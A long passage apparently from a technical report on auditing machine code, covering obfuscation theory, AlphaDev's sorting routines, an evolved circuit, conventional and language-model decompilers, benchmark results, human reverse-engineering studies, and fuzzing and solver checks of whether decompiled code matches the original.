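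Rice's theorem applies to Python as much as to machine code, so it is not an argument for readable languages in particular. It also does not rule out translation, since the line-by-line method preserves a program's behaviour without deciding anything about it. People can still analyse particular programs, as in the earlier two-line proof that the nine bytes multiply by 12. A tool can also handle every program if it is allowed to answer "don't know".

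Authors can make analysis easier by writing only programs that a tool can handle. Engel and colleagues give the example of programs that rewrite their own instructions. Whether a program ever does this depends on its behaviour and is undecidable in general. But a program cannot do it if no part of memory is both writable and executable, and a tool can check this from the memory settings alone. Such a rule excludes some harmless programs, but it guarantees that the rest never rewrite their own instructions. A tool may also handle the output of just one compiler. *DeCompCert* (2026), for example, presents a verified decompiler for ARM programs generated by CompCert.

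### Programs made to resist reading

The obstacles so far have been accidental, but an author may also want to keep readers from understanding a program. Cryptographers have studied to what extent this is possible. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but reveals as little as possible about how it works. Ideally, someone with the rewritten code could learn no more from it than from running the program on a remote computer and seeing its answers.

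Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can rewrite every program so that its code reveals only what someone could learn by running it. Their proof uses two small programs that share two long secret numbers. Program A returns the second number if it receives the first, and 0 for anything else. Program B takes another program as its input, runs it on the first secret number, and returns 1 if the answer is the second.

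Someone who can only send inputs to A and B has practically no chance of guessing the first number, so to them A looks like a program that always returns 0. But someone who has A's text can give it to B, and B will return 1. This also works with an obfuscated version of A, because that version must still give the right answers, so any version of A's text reveals something that the answers alone do not.

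This does not help auditors much, because the proof depends on specially constructed programs and does not rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation. The same paper defined one of them, indistinguishability obfuscation. It concerns two programs of the same size that give the same answer for every input. If one of them is obfuscated, the obfuscation is secure if no efficient algorithm can do better than guessing which one it was. For example, one program might compute `hours * 12` and the other `(hours + 2 * hours) * 4`, padded to the same length. After obfuscation, a reader could not tell which formula the author had used.

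Up to differences in program size, no other method can hide more than indistinguishability obfuscation. Suppose a better obfuscator existed. Somebody could run a program through it and then apply indistinguishability obfuscation to the output. The final text would reveal no more than that output did. But it would also be indistinguishable from what they would get by padding the original program to the size of that output and applying indistinguishability obfuscation directly, so the direct method hides just as much.

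For years it was unclear whether such an obfuscator could exist. Researchers broke several early candidates, which relied on new mathematical tools. Jain, Lin and Sahai then showed how to build one in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020). Its security depends on the assumption that four mathematical problems, which cryptographers had already studied for other reasons, are hard to solve. The construction was far too slow for ordinary software, so its importance is theoretical.

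An auditor could still run such a program and translate it line by line into faithful C. But even after reading the C, the auditor might have no practical way to find out how the program works, or to rule out unusual behaviour on some rare input. If authors may have something to hide, a rule has to require them to provide a readable version when they write the program, along with some way to check that it matches, rather than depend on the auditor's skill at translating. The rule also has to allow the auditor to reject programs that come without a readable version.

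### A sorting routine and an evolved circuit

Most machine-made programs are not obfuscated, and whether people can understand them is a practical question. The answer was very different for two well-known examples, a set of sorting routines that Google DeepMind's AlphaDev system discovered in 2023 and an electronic circuit from 1996.

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) set up AlphaDev's task as a game in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. Each move added an assembly instruction, and the reward depended on whether the routine sorted correctly and how short or fast it was. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version in the comparison.

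The researchers could explain the saving. Call the numbers A, B and C. The routine first puts B and C in order, so that B is no larger than C. The human version then computes the smallest of all three numbers. But since C cannot be smaller than B, it is enough to take the smaller of A and B, and this saves an instruction. The last part of AlphaDev's routine computes:

- first number: the smaller of A and B
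- second number: the larger of B and min(A, C)
- third number: the larger of A and C

For 3, 1, 2 this gives 1, 2, 3. For 3, 2, 1, where B and C are in the wrong order, it gives 2, 2, 3 and loses the 1. The last part looks like a mistake to anyone who doesn't know that the first part has already put B and C in order.

In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023) ran DeepMind's published fragment on its own with 3, 1, 2 and got 2, 1, 3. The version DeepMind contributed to LLVM included a comment that the last two numbers must already be in order, and Justine then rewrote the routine in short, readable C with the same condition. But the missing condition cannot fully explain the wrong result, because 1 and 2 were already in order. Either the published fragment or Justine's transcription of it must contain another error.

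People soon understood the problem well enough to improve on the result. Mankowitz and colleagues had stated that a brute-force search proved no routine for sorting three numbers could have fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents a 14-instruction routine that uses a loop and a 15-instruction routine that runs straight through. The original claim may still hold for the limited instruction set AlphaDev could use. Neri also wrote a version in plain C that needed 18 instructions but ran faster than AlphaDev's in every published test.

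The 1996 circuit was much harder to explain. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit could use 100 small cells on a chip where software can change each cell's function and connections, but it had no clock to time the tones. A program started with 50 random designs, tested each on the real chip, and bred new designs from the better ones with small random changes. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best design worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see.

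Only 32 of the cells mattered, but some of those had no connecting path to the output. When Thompson fixed one such cell at a constant value, the circuit worked much worse. He suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

Researchers later ran tests that let them explain part of the circuit. It worked less well on another chip of the same type, and not at all in a simulation or when they rebuilt it from separate components. All the activity they could measure stopped during each pulse of the tone, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, the circuit responded correctly to the pulse's length. They could explain how most of the circuit used this information but not how the chip stored it. Their best guess was an electric charge that slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the chip.

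Thompson's whole design fits in 1,800 bits (225 bytes), and AlphaDev's routines are also tiny by software standards, so length does not explain why one was so much harder to understand than the other.

Novelty doesn't seem to be what makes a program hard to explain either. AlphaDev's routine for sorting up to four numbers takes a different approach from the human one and has 37 instructions instead of 66. Mankowitz and colleagues could still explain the routine with a simple diagram. It sorts the first three numbers, then puts the fourth in its place.

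Missing concepts better explain why some programs are hard to understand. AlphaDev's routines consist of comparisons and moves that programmers already knew, and people needed only one extra fact to understand them, that B and C were in order. Thompson's circuit used a physical effect that a wiring diagram does not show, so people could read the complete design without learning how the circuit worked.

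Two cases are not much evidence, and one of them involves hardware. Chip makers try to keep such physical effects from influencing programs, so software is unlikely to puzzle people in quite the same way. But a program could still depend on patterns that people have no words for, as some neural networks may.

An incomplete explanation can also be enough for some purposes. An engineer who wanted to use Thompson's circuit would worry that it might suddenly fail after running for a long time. The researchers found that every pulse returned the chip's logic to the same fixed state, so a fault was very unlikely to build up over time. They could conclude this without knowing how the circuit measured the pulses.

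## How decompilers rebuild source code from machine code

An analyst who has a program only as machine code usually starts with a conventional decompiler, which works by fixed rules. Two of the best known are Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency publishes, and Hex-Rays, which comes with the commercial tool IDA Pro. Since 2024, researchers have been using language models to improve the output of these tools or to replace them.

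### From bytes to pseudo-C

The x86-64 function below adds up a list of numbers, such as the hours someone worked each day of a week. At the start, `%rdi` holds the list's address in memory and `%rsi` holds the number of entries.

```
start:  xorl  %eax, %eax      set the total to 0
check:  testq %rsi, %rsi      look at the number of entries left
        jle   done            if it is 0 or less, go to "done"
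        addq  (%rdi), %rax    add the entry at this address to the total
        addq  $8, %rdi        move the address on by 8 bytes
        subq  $1, %rsi        count one entry fewer
        jmp   check           go back to "check"
done:   ret                   return the total
```

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, a comparison of five decompilers, describe the steps that such tools have in common. For this function, the steps would go roughly like this:

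1. Disassembly. The decompiler reads the file's headers to find the machine code and decodes the bytes. For example, 48 83 c7 08 becomes `addq $8, %rdi`. The labels "check" and "done" are not in the binary, where a jump like these contains only a distance, so the decompiler works out where each jump lands.
2. Lifting to an intermediate representation. The decompiler rewrites each instruction as simple operations that spell out all its effects. `addq (%rdi), %rax` becomes a load of 8 bytes from memory, an addition, and several notes that the processor keeps about the result, such as whether it was zero. Ghidra calls its intermediate representation P-code. It has the same form for every processor, so most of the later steps can be the same for Intel and ARM.
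3. Recovering control flow. The decompiler divides the operations into blocks that always run from start to finish, and records which block can follow which. This function has four: the first instruction, the check, the four instructions that process an entry, and the return. The third block leads back to the second, so there is a loop, and since the check comes first, it is a `while` loop. When the blocks fit no such pattern, the decompiler prints a `goto`.
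4. Inferring types. The function reads `%rdi` and `%rsi` before it writes to them, so they must be inputs. It loads 8 bytes from the address in `%rdi`, which must therefore point to 8-byte values. `jle` is the jump for numbers that can be negative, so the count is a signed number. Addition works the same way for signed and unsigned numbers, so the decompiler can only guess which kind the list contains.
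5. Printing. The decompiler writes everything out as pseudo-C. In Ghidra's style, the result would look something like this:

```c
long FUN_00101139(long *param_1, long param_2)
{
  long lVar1 = 0;
  while (0 < param_2) {
    lVar1 = lVar1 + *param_1;
    param_1 = param_1 + 1;
    param_2 = param_2 - 1;
  }
  return lVar1;
}
```

A C programmer can follow this, although it doesn't mention hours. Mistakes are more likely in larger functions, and a wrong type can cause serious errors. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe a function that checks five numbers in turn and returns the position of the first one that is not above zero. The decompiler angr turned it into a tidy chain of `if` statements but declared the numbers unsigned, so C treats −1 as 4,294,967,295 and wrongly counts it as above zero. Ghidra's version was harder to read and included the line `return (0 < e) + 4;`, which gives 5 if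 `e` is positive and 4 otherwise, but it handled negative numbers correctly.

Conventional pseudo-C is mainly for reading, and most of it does not compile. *AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested IDA Pro on C versions of two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval and the larger MBPP. Only 18% of the functions it produced compiled, but most of those also passed their tests, giving an overall re-execution rate of 15%. A low re-execution rate does not show that an analyst would be misled, because a compiler rejects made-up types such as Ghidra's `undefined4` even when a reader can easily guess what they mean.

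### Adding a language model

The most direct method is to give a language model the assembly and ask for C. LLM4Decompile takes an existing coding model and trains it further on pairs of assembly and source code. Nova adds extensive training on assembly before this step. SCCDEC compiles the model's first draft and gives the model the resulting pair of assembly and C as an example before a second attempt. In all three, the model has to find the loops and types by itself.

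Other methods start from pseudo-C, so that a conventional decompiler has already done this work. A model might turn the function above into:

```c
long sum_array(const long *values, long count)
{
    long total = 0;
    for (long i = 0; i < count; i++)
        total += values[i];
    return total;
}
```

The new names describe what the code does with the numbers.

One version of LLM4Decompile works this way. DeGPT gives one model three roles. The referee decides whether a function needs simpler structure, comments or better names, the advisor proposes the changes, and the operator rejects those that seem to alter what the code does. FidelityGPT looks for places where the pseudo-C seems distorted, then corrects them, using similar cases from a database.

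SK2Decompile splits the work between two models. The first recovers the structure, and in the example it might replace the `while` loop with a `for` loop. The second supplies names such as `values` and `total`. The two tasks require different skills, so the researchers train each model for only one of them.

In *CoDe-R* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a model writes two versions of each function, one of them guided by another model's short summary of the function's purpose. The system compiles both versions and compares the resulting assembly with the original. It keeps the version guided by the summary if that version compiles and matches at least as well as the other. On HumanEval, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer reached a re-execution rate of 50.0% with this method and 44.8% without it, compared with 19.8% for Ghidra alone.

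A system can also send error messages back to the model and ask for a repair. In an example from Liu, Sun and colleagues, the original function builds a list that starts with the input and goes up in twos, so an input of 3 should give 3, 5, 7. The model's first draft was readable and it compiled, but it gave 3, 7, 9 because the formula for the later entries was `(i + 1) * 2 + size`. After the model was given the failed test result, it changed the formula to `i * 2 + a1`, which is correct.

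Agent4Decompile divides this kind of repair into separate roles for fixing syntax, compiler errors and wrong results, and a script checks each draft. AutoDecompiler, by Liu, Sun and colleagues, can make up to three attempts at each function. They trained it by rewarding drafts that compile and pass tests and penalizing a later draft that is worse than an earlier one.

Language models can slightly change a program's behaviour, which matters especially to auditors. Yoda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation*, warn that models easily lose details such as error handling and missing boundary checks, where vulnerabilities tend to arise. A model might therefore "correct" the flaw an auditor is looking for.

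### Eight methods and 45,000 samples

Kohli and colleagues compared these methods in October 2026. They took 500 C functions of varying difficulty from ExeBench, a public collection, and compiled them for nine processor architectures at five optimisation levels. Four of the architectures are standard for computers and phones, and five are for embedded devices such as routers and sensors. Each binary came in two versions, with and without symbols, for a total of 45,000 samples (500 × 9 × 5 × 2).

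They used seven measures:

- Callable rate: the share of functions that compile and that the test program can call, which requires the right number and types of inputs.
- Re-execution rate: the share that also pass their tests.
- Byte match: the share that compile back to the original machine code, apart from addresses that the tools fill in later.
- Readability gain: how much more readable the result is than the pseudo-C.
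- Text similarity: how few characters somebody would have to change to get the original source code.
- Structural similarity: how much of the original's syntax tree reappears.
- Data-flow similarity: how far values pass between variables as they do in the original.

The readability gain relies on the Relative Readability Index, or R2I. R2I combines 31 features of the code, taken from its syntax tree, into a score between 0 and 1. Kohli and colleagues subtract the score of Ghidra's pseudo-C from the score of the model's version:

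readability gain = R2I(model's code) − R2I(pseudo-C)

A gain of 0.4 means the model's version scored 0.4 higher than the pseudo-C an analyst would otherwise read. No person judges the code, and R2I does not measure whether the names are accurate.

The table gives averages over all 45,000 samples.

| Method | Starts from | Callable | Re-execution | Byte match | Readability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
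| Agent4Decompile | pseudo-C | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | pseudo-C | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | pseudo-C | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile | pseudo-C | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| DeGPT | pseudo-C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| SCCDEC | assembly | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile | assembly | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.47 |
| Nova | assembly | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.29 |

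Agent4Decompile produced working code most often, but its code was hardly more readable than the pseudo-C. When a function could be called, Agent4Decompile's version passed its tests about nine times in ten, and SK2Decompile's about six in ten. Many of the other failures came from a wrong signature, which is the function's list of inputs and the type of its result. Kohli and colleagues found that models are better at writing code that compiles than at getting the signature right.

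The three methods that start from assembly did so badly partly because their developers trained them for x86-64. The assembly version of LLM4Decompile had a re-execution rate of 0.22 on that architecture and 0.00 on the older 32-bit version of the same processor family. Pseudo-C looks much the same whatever the processor, so methods that start from it worked far better after the change. SK2Decompile, for example, scored 0.39 on x86-64 and 0.42 on the 32-bit version.

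In a smaller experiment, Kohli and colleagues compared the inputs directly by giving one model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, 50 functions at two optimisation levels. The model got one attempt at each. Its re-execution rate was 6% with raw bytes, 8% with P-code, 25% with assembly and 47% with pseudo-C. Although P-code comes from an extra step of analysis, the model did worse with it than with assembly, perhaps because it had seen little P-code in training. The loops and types that Ghidra recovers in the later steps seem to be what helps.

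Optimisation made the task harder, lowering Agent4Decompile's re-execution rate from 0.64 without optimisation to 0.54 at the highest level. The rate was only about 0.41 on Thumb-2, a compact instruction set for small ARM chips that is common in embedded devices. Removing the symbols made almost no difference to whether the code worked, with rates of 0.59 and 0.58.

### Working code and readable code

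The small gain in readability for Agent4Decompile is probably a side effect of its repairs. Kohli and colleagues tested this on the same 50 functions by giving Gemma 4 the compiler's error messages for its first draft and letting it try once more. The re-execution rate rose from 47% to 59% of the samples, a relative increase of 25.5%, even though the model received no test results. Many drafts evidently had the right logic but failed to compile because of a smaller mistake.

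The readability gain fell by 18.3%, from about 0.40 to 0.33, after a single round of repair. The model had added defensive code to make the program compile, which gave readers more to get through. The result was still clearly more readable than the pseudo-C. Agent4Decompile uses more stages of repair, and almost all of the gain was gone by the end.

In another version of the experiment, a second role reviewed the draft without using a compiler. This raised the readability gain by 13.8% and the re-execution rate by 8.5%, less than the compiler's messages did. Kohli and colleagues did not test the review and the compiler's messages together. A rule requiring faithful and readable translations might need both, with a final step to tidy the working code and a check that it still works.

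### Rust, Go and other languages

Almost all of this research concerns programs originally written in C. To test other languages, Kohli and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 translate 50 C functions into C++, Rust, Go, Fortran and Ada, and checked the translations with the original tests. They then compiled everything and asked Gemma 4 to recover each program, with one round of compiler messages. The table shows the percentage of recovered programs that passed their tests.

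| Original language | Recovered in that language | Recovered in C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 59 | 59 |
| Go | 16 | 7 |
| C++ | 12 | 27 |
| Fortran | 11 | 29 |
| Rust | 1 | 10 |
| Ada | 1 | 13 |

The recovered code usually compiled, except in Ada. In C++, Go, Rust and Fortran, 94% to 100% of functions did. But 80% to 88% of the C++ and Rust functions compiled but could not be called because their signatures were wrong, so the scores for those two languages may understate how much of the logic the model recovered. Fortran programs mostly ran but gave wrong answers, which is a clearer failure to recover the logic.

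For most of these languages, the model did better when it wrote C. An auditor would usually accept a C version of a Rust program, since the purpose is to understand it, but even in C, nine in ten attempts failed. Go and Rust binaries contain a lot of code that the programmer never wrote, such as checks that a list index is within range and, in Go, code that frees unused memory. The model had trouble separating this code from the program's own logic. Ghidra makes this harder by printing everything in the style of C.

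These results matter for AI-written code because AI systems can choose which programming language to use. If they wrote more Rust and less C, the binaries would be harder to translate back into source code with present tools, although the original Rust source is readable as long as it exists. A new language made for AI agents would start with no decompiler designed for it, unless its compiler translates it into C first, as NanoLang's does.

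### Stronger models and whole programs

Kohli and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their figures do not measure what the best models can do. They replaced the general-purpose model in Agent4Decompile, FidelityGPT and DeGPT with Gemma 4, while the other methods use their own, mostly small, models. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested stronger models on HumanEval and MBPP. All their binaries were for x86-64, and the table gives the average re-execution rate over four optimisation levels.

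| System | Starts from | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | assembly | 60.1% | 55.8% |
| Codex, an agent using GPT-5.6 | assembly | 66.3% | 51.9% |
| AutoDecompiler, 30 billion parameters | assembly | 88.1% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | pseudo-C | 72.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek Harness, an agent using DeepSeek-V4 | pseudo-C | 93.8% | 60.9% |
| AutoDecompiler, 30 billion parameters | pseudo-C | 98.7% | 68.3% |

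GPT-5.6 had no special training in decompilation, yet it recovered more than half of the functions from assembly alone. Zhang and Li measured 17.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the HumanEval exercises, although the two studies may have set up the test differently. Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.6, so its score is not an upper limit.

AutoDecompiler's 98.7% on HumanEval is limited evidence that decompilation is nearly solved, because the exercises are short and public, and may have been in the underlying models' training data. AutoDecompiler also receives the error messages and failed tests from its earlier attempts. Its score also depends on the tools used. Liu, Sun and colleagues had trained it on pseudo-C from IDA Pro, and when they switched to Ghidra, its score dropped to 64.1%. With a different compiler, Clang, it dropped to 75.2%.

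Whole programs are much harder to decompile than single functions. Liu, Huang and colleagues wrote 240 small test functions, grouped them into eight source files and compiled these in different ways to get 640 binaries. They ran the binaries through five conventional decompilers, then gave three language models up to 50 rounds to make the decompiled code compile. With the best pairing of decompiler and model, 22.3% of the programs behaved at least partly like the original, and only 1.2% printed exactly the same output.

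Each program in the test contains 30 of the functions on average. If a decompiler got each function right nine times out of ten, and the errors were independent, it would get all 30 right in only about 4% of programs that size.

The choice of decompiler mattered far more than the choice of model. The best decompiler did about 20 times as well as the worst on this test of behaviour, while the best repair model did only 1.6 times as well as the worst. Lost types accounted for about 19% of the errors that the models had to repair. Some information, such as certain features of C++ and of 64-bit ARM code, was lost too early for any model to recover it. However, the three models were only asked to repair pseudo-C, and a strong model that could also examine the binary might recover more.

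### Matching a game byte for byte

Hobbyists who rebuild old games aim for a byte-for-byte match, which is a stricter check than passing tests. They write C for one function, compile it with the compiler and settings the game's developers used, and compare the result with the original bytes. If the bytes differ, the position of the difference shows which instruction to look at, and they change the C and try again.

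Suppose a game contains the nine bytes that multiply by 12. The line `return hours * 13;` compiles to different bytes, so comparing them with the original reveals the mistake. Both `return hours * 12;` and `return years * 12;` compile to the same nine bytes. A match guarantees that the function behaves like the original on every input, as long as the code and data it uses also match, but it doesn't show that the names are right or that the C is easy to read.

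The check can also reject correct code. Two versions of a function that always give the same answers can compile to different instructions, for example because two statements are in a different order. This is why only 22% of Agent4Decompile's functions matched byte for byte in Kohli and colleagues' evaluation, although 58% passed their tests.

An AI agent can repeat this cycle of writing, compiling and comparing for as long as it takes, without anyone having to judge the intermediate attempts. 404 Media (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...*, reported in October that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild commercial games, work that used to take teams of volunteers years. That month, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot (2026), in *Decompilation on Steroids*, explains that game decompilation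 suits agents because software can check the result against the original.

These projects show that AI can recover large programs when it can check that its source code compiles to exactly the original bytes, but this check requires the original compiler. If an AI system wrote machine code directly, there might be no C program that compiles to the same bytes. SuperCoder's assembly, for instance, was often faster than gcc's because it differed from what gcc would produce. Without an exact match, a translator would have to rely on tests or on a proof that the C program behaves like the machine code.

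### People reading decompiled programs

None of these measures shows whether a translation helps somebody understand a program. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decompiling the Synergy* with 24 experts and 24 novices in reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works without its source code.

Each participant received two programs, each with 26 functions and 400 to 500 lines of code. One was a server controlled from another computer, and the other was a file manager that encrypts its files. Both had security flaws, and the task was to explain how an attacker could read a secret file. Participants could read the code in IDA Pro but not run it. For one program, chosen at random, they could also use a language model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to summarise functions, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions.

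Two researchers scored each written explanation from 0 to 8. Most of the points were for specific discoveries, such as recognising an encryption method or noticing that a password key was easy to guess. The score divided by the time taken gave a rate of understanding in points per minute.

The novices' rate rose by about 98% with a language model, from roughly 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, and no longer differed significantly from the experts'. The experts' rate hardly changed. Experts with a model spent much less time on standard algorithms, which the model recognised quickly, but they took more than three times as long as experts without one on two functions with custom logic.

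The scoring may have favoured the model, because several points were for naming standard algorithms such as Base64, a common way of encoding data, and a language model can often recognise these immediately. A novice could earn such a point by copying the name. One expert worried that novices would "reverse a lot of programs without actually understanding what's going on". However, points for finding the flaws required more than naming algorithms.

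The models also did some harm. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory error that the model had suggested, and each spent more than twice the average time on the function involved. Participants who more often asked the model to look for vulnerabilities tended to score lower. But using a model did not make misunderstandings more common overall. They appeared in 10 of the 48 explanations written with a model and 10 of the 48 written without one.

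Better-labelled code did not necessarily lead to better understanding. With a model's help, experts ended up with an average of 84 recovered names, types and comments instead of 54, and novices with 67 instead of 41. People who added more of these themselves tended to score higher, but scores were not higher when the model added more. People did well when they read the model's summary of a function and then chose a name for it. This is only a correlation, and people who already understand a function find it easier to name, but it suggests that an auditor may learn more from labelling part of a translation themselves than from reading one that is already fully labelled.

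How people used the model mattered more than how often they used it. The ten fastest participants averaged 1.7 questions per function, compared with 3.4 for the ten slowest. Nearly all of the fastest participants asked their questions when they first opened a function. The fastest participants also relied on the model less for long functions. The slowest may have asked more because they were stuck.

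Newer models can do the whole task alone. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same two programs. The models could use IDA Pro but, like the people, could not run the programs. Each model made five attempts at each program, and GPT-5.1 graded the explanations on a seven-point version of the scale. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the best human participants on both programs, meaning the researchers could rule out a shortfall of more than one point. The other six models were less consistent.

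Human analysts followed the program's structure and kept returning to functions they had already seen, while the strong models jumped around, collected as much code as they could and rarely looked at anything twice. Richer versions of the code helped the weaker open-weight models a lot, but Doria and colleagues detected no significant change for the leading closed models. Pseudo-C apparently gave those models enough information, at least for programs this small.

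A model can't read a whole program at once if the program exceeds its context window, the amount of text it can handle at one time. Doria and colleagues compared the lengths of 4,000 real binaries with a window of a million tokens. Depending on the group of programs, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too long as pseudo-C, and assembly took up about twice as much space. For programs that don't fit, an AI system would have to choose which parts to read and keep notes on the rest, much as the human analysts did.

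## Checking that the readable version matches the program that runs

An auditor reads a translation to learn what the running program does, so the two must behave the same way. The easiest check is to run both on some inputs and compare the results. A byte-for-byte match or a mathematical proof gives more assurance, but neither is always possible. If the original source code still exists, the auditor may not need a translation, only evidence that the program came from that source.

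### Translations that pass their tests and are still wrong

A re-execution rate usually depends on a small, fixed set of tests for each function. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski) measures how much such tests miss. One example is `decode6`, a function from ExeBench that converts a position number into grid coordinates. It divides the grid into bands six columns wide, and the last band gets the remaining columns. The numbering goes row by row through one band before moving to the next.

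A grid with 16 columns and 8 rows has two bands of six columns and a last band of four. Position 100 is in the last band. SK2Decompile, a decompiler that uses a language model, wrote a version that stores two different widths in a single variable. For positions in the last band, the code replaces the 6 with a 4, then uses the 4 to calculate where the band starts.

| Step for position 100 | Original | SK2Decompile's version |
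|---|---|---|
| Bands before this one: 100 ÷ (6 × 8), rounded down | 2 | 2 |
| Positions in those bands | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
| Position within the last band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
| x: columns before the band, plus the remainder after dividing by 4 | 2 × 6 + 0 = 12 | 2 × 4 + 0 = 8 |
| y: 7 minus the number of full rows of 4 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 9 = −2 |

The original returns (12, 6). SK2Decompile's version returns (8, −2), which is not on the grid. It still passes all ten tests that ExeBench supplies, because none of them reaches the last band. LLM4Decompile's version also passes all ten, but it replaces a division with a multiplication, and the product overflows on very large grids. On 100 new inputs, SK2Decompile's version was right 70 times and LLM4Decompile's 66 times. The conventional decompilers Ghidra and Hex-Rays, which had kept the original arithmetic, were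 right on all 100.

Liu, Raff and Micinski's tool generates such inputs automatically:

1. It writes a driver for the original function, a short program that turns a string of bytes into the function's inputs and calls it.
2. A fuzzer runs the driver many times with randomly altered bytes. It keeps the inputs that reach parts of the function that earlier inputs missed.
3. The tool compiles the decompiled version and runs it on the same inputs.
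4. It compares the values that the two versions return and the data they leave in memory, and it notes any crash or endless loop.

The inputs reached between 84% and 99% of the lines in an average function, depending on the collection. A single disagreement proves that the two versions differ, but versions that agree on every tested input may still differ on one the fuzzer never tried. The true number of wrong translations is therefore at least as high as the tool reports. The tool generates inputs from the original source code, which an auditor may not have, but the binary could serve the same purpose because it also produces the correct outputs.

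In three collections of short functions, 12,133 translations passed all the supplied tests, but 4.9% of these behaved differently from the original on at least one new input. About three quarters of the faulty translations returned or stored a wrong value without crashing, so nothing would have alerted a user.

The researchers also tested functions from real projects, including 291 from GitHub libraries and 287 with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. For the vulnerable functions, they also collected inputs that cause a crash. The table gives percentages of all functions in each group. "Crash gone" means the translation compiles but no longer crashes on an input that crashes the original.

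| System | GitHub: compiles | GitHub: same behaviour | Vulnerable: compiles | Vulnerable: same behaviour | Vulnerable: crash gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75 | 74 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| LLM4Decompile, from Ghidra's output | 90 | 62 | 64 | 38 | 9 |
| DeGPT, from Ghidra's output | 74 | 69 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Hex-Rays | 81 | 78 | 23 | 19 | 1 |
| SK2Decompile, from Hex-Rays's output | 41 | 32 | 11 | 7 | 2 |
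| GLM-5.2, from Hex-Rays's output | 80 | 71 | 31 | 25 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41 | 28 | 23 | 8 | 4 |

LLM4Decompile raised the share of GitHub functions that compile from 75% to 90%, but the share that behave like the original fell from 74% to 62%. It correctly translated 42 functions on which Ghidra had failed, but mistranslated 77 that Ghidra had got right. Ranking these systems by how often their output compiles would put LLM4Decompile first, although Hex-Rays without any language model preserved behaviour most often.

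LLM4Decompile translated more of the vulnerable functions correctly than Ghidra did. But for 25 of the 287 functions (8.7%), its translation no longer crashed, so an auditor who tested only the translation would conclude that the flaw did not exist. Auditors can avoid this mistake by repeating every important test on the original binary, including tests that find nothing wrong. None of the systems used a leading closed model, which might make fewer such mistakes.

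### Placeholders and inventions

Conventional decompilers print a placeholder for anything they cannot recover from the binary. For example, Hex-Rays might print `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, meaning the four-byte value stored 40 bytes after the address `a1`. The value might be a customer's balance, but the binary doesn't contain that information.

A language model might turn this into `customer->balance`, which is much easier to read. For the code to compile, the model also has to declare what a customer record contains. If it makes an earlier field four bytes too long, `balance` ends up 44 bytes from the start, and the recompiled program reads the wrong data even though the code looks right and compiles.

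Liu, Raff and Micinski found that most of the language-model systems removed between 40% and 98% of the placeholders. They then looked for names of fields, types and functions that appeared in neither the original source nor the decompiler's output. Among GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with such a name behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the others. The new names may not have caused the errors, since difficult functions could lead to both. However, the gap remained among functions of similar length.

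In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 12% of the new names referred to something that did not exist. Most of the rest renamed or replaced something real, often by calling a standard library function where the project had its own version. This substitution can matter too, since a project's own version may add a safety check.

Replacing a placeholder with an invented name hides from an auditor where the decompiler lacked information and what to investigate. Pseudo-C, which keeps the placeholders, is therefore more useful than it looks, at least for someone trained to read it. DeGPT, which edits the pseudo-C lightly and removed only 16% of the placeholders, stayed close to Ghidra in the table above. A translator could also leave the placeholder in the code and put its guess in a comment, where a wrong guess cannot change the program's behaviour.

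### Searching for a difference with a solver

A fuzzer finds differences partly by luck. SymDec, a system presented in *Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026), instead uses symbolic execution, which runs a function on unknowns such as x in place of particular numbers. For each path through the function, SymDec records which inputs lead down that path and a formula for the result.

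It does this for the original binary and for the recompiled translation, then passes the formulas to a solver, a program that looks for values that meet a set of conditions. Here, the solver looks for an input that makes the two results differ. If it finds one, SymDec runs both programs on that input to confirm the difference, and a language model uses the example to correct the translation.

One of their examples is a function that checks whether a request stays within a block of memory. The translation adds the request's starting position to its length and compares the sum with the size of the block. This fails when the sum doesn't fit in 32 bits. If a request starts at position 4,294,967,200 and is 96 bytes long, the sum wraps around to 0, so the translation accepts the request, while the original rejects it. Hand-written tests would easily miss this, and an attacker might look for it.

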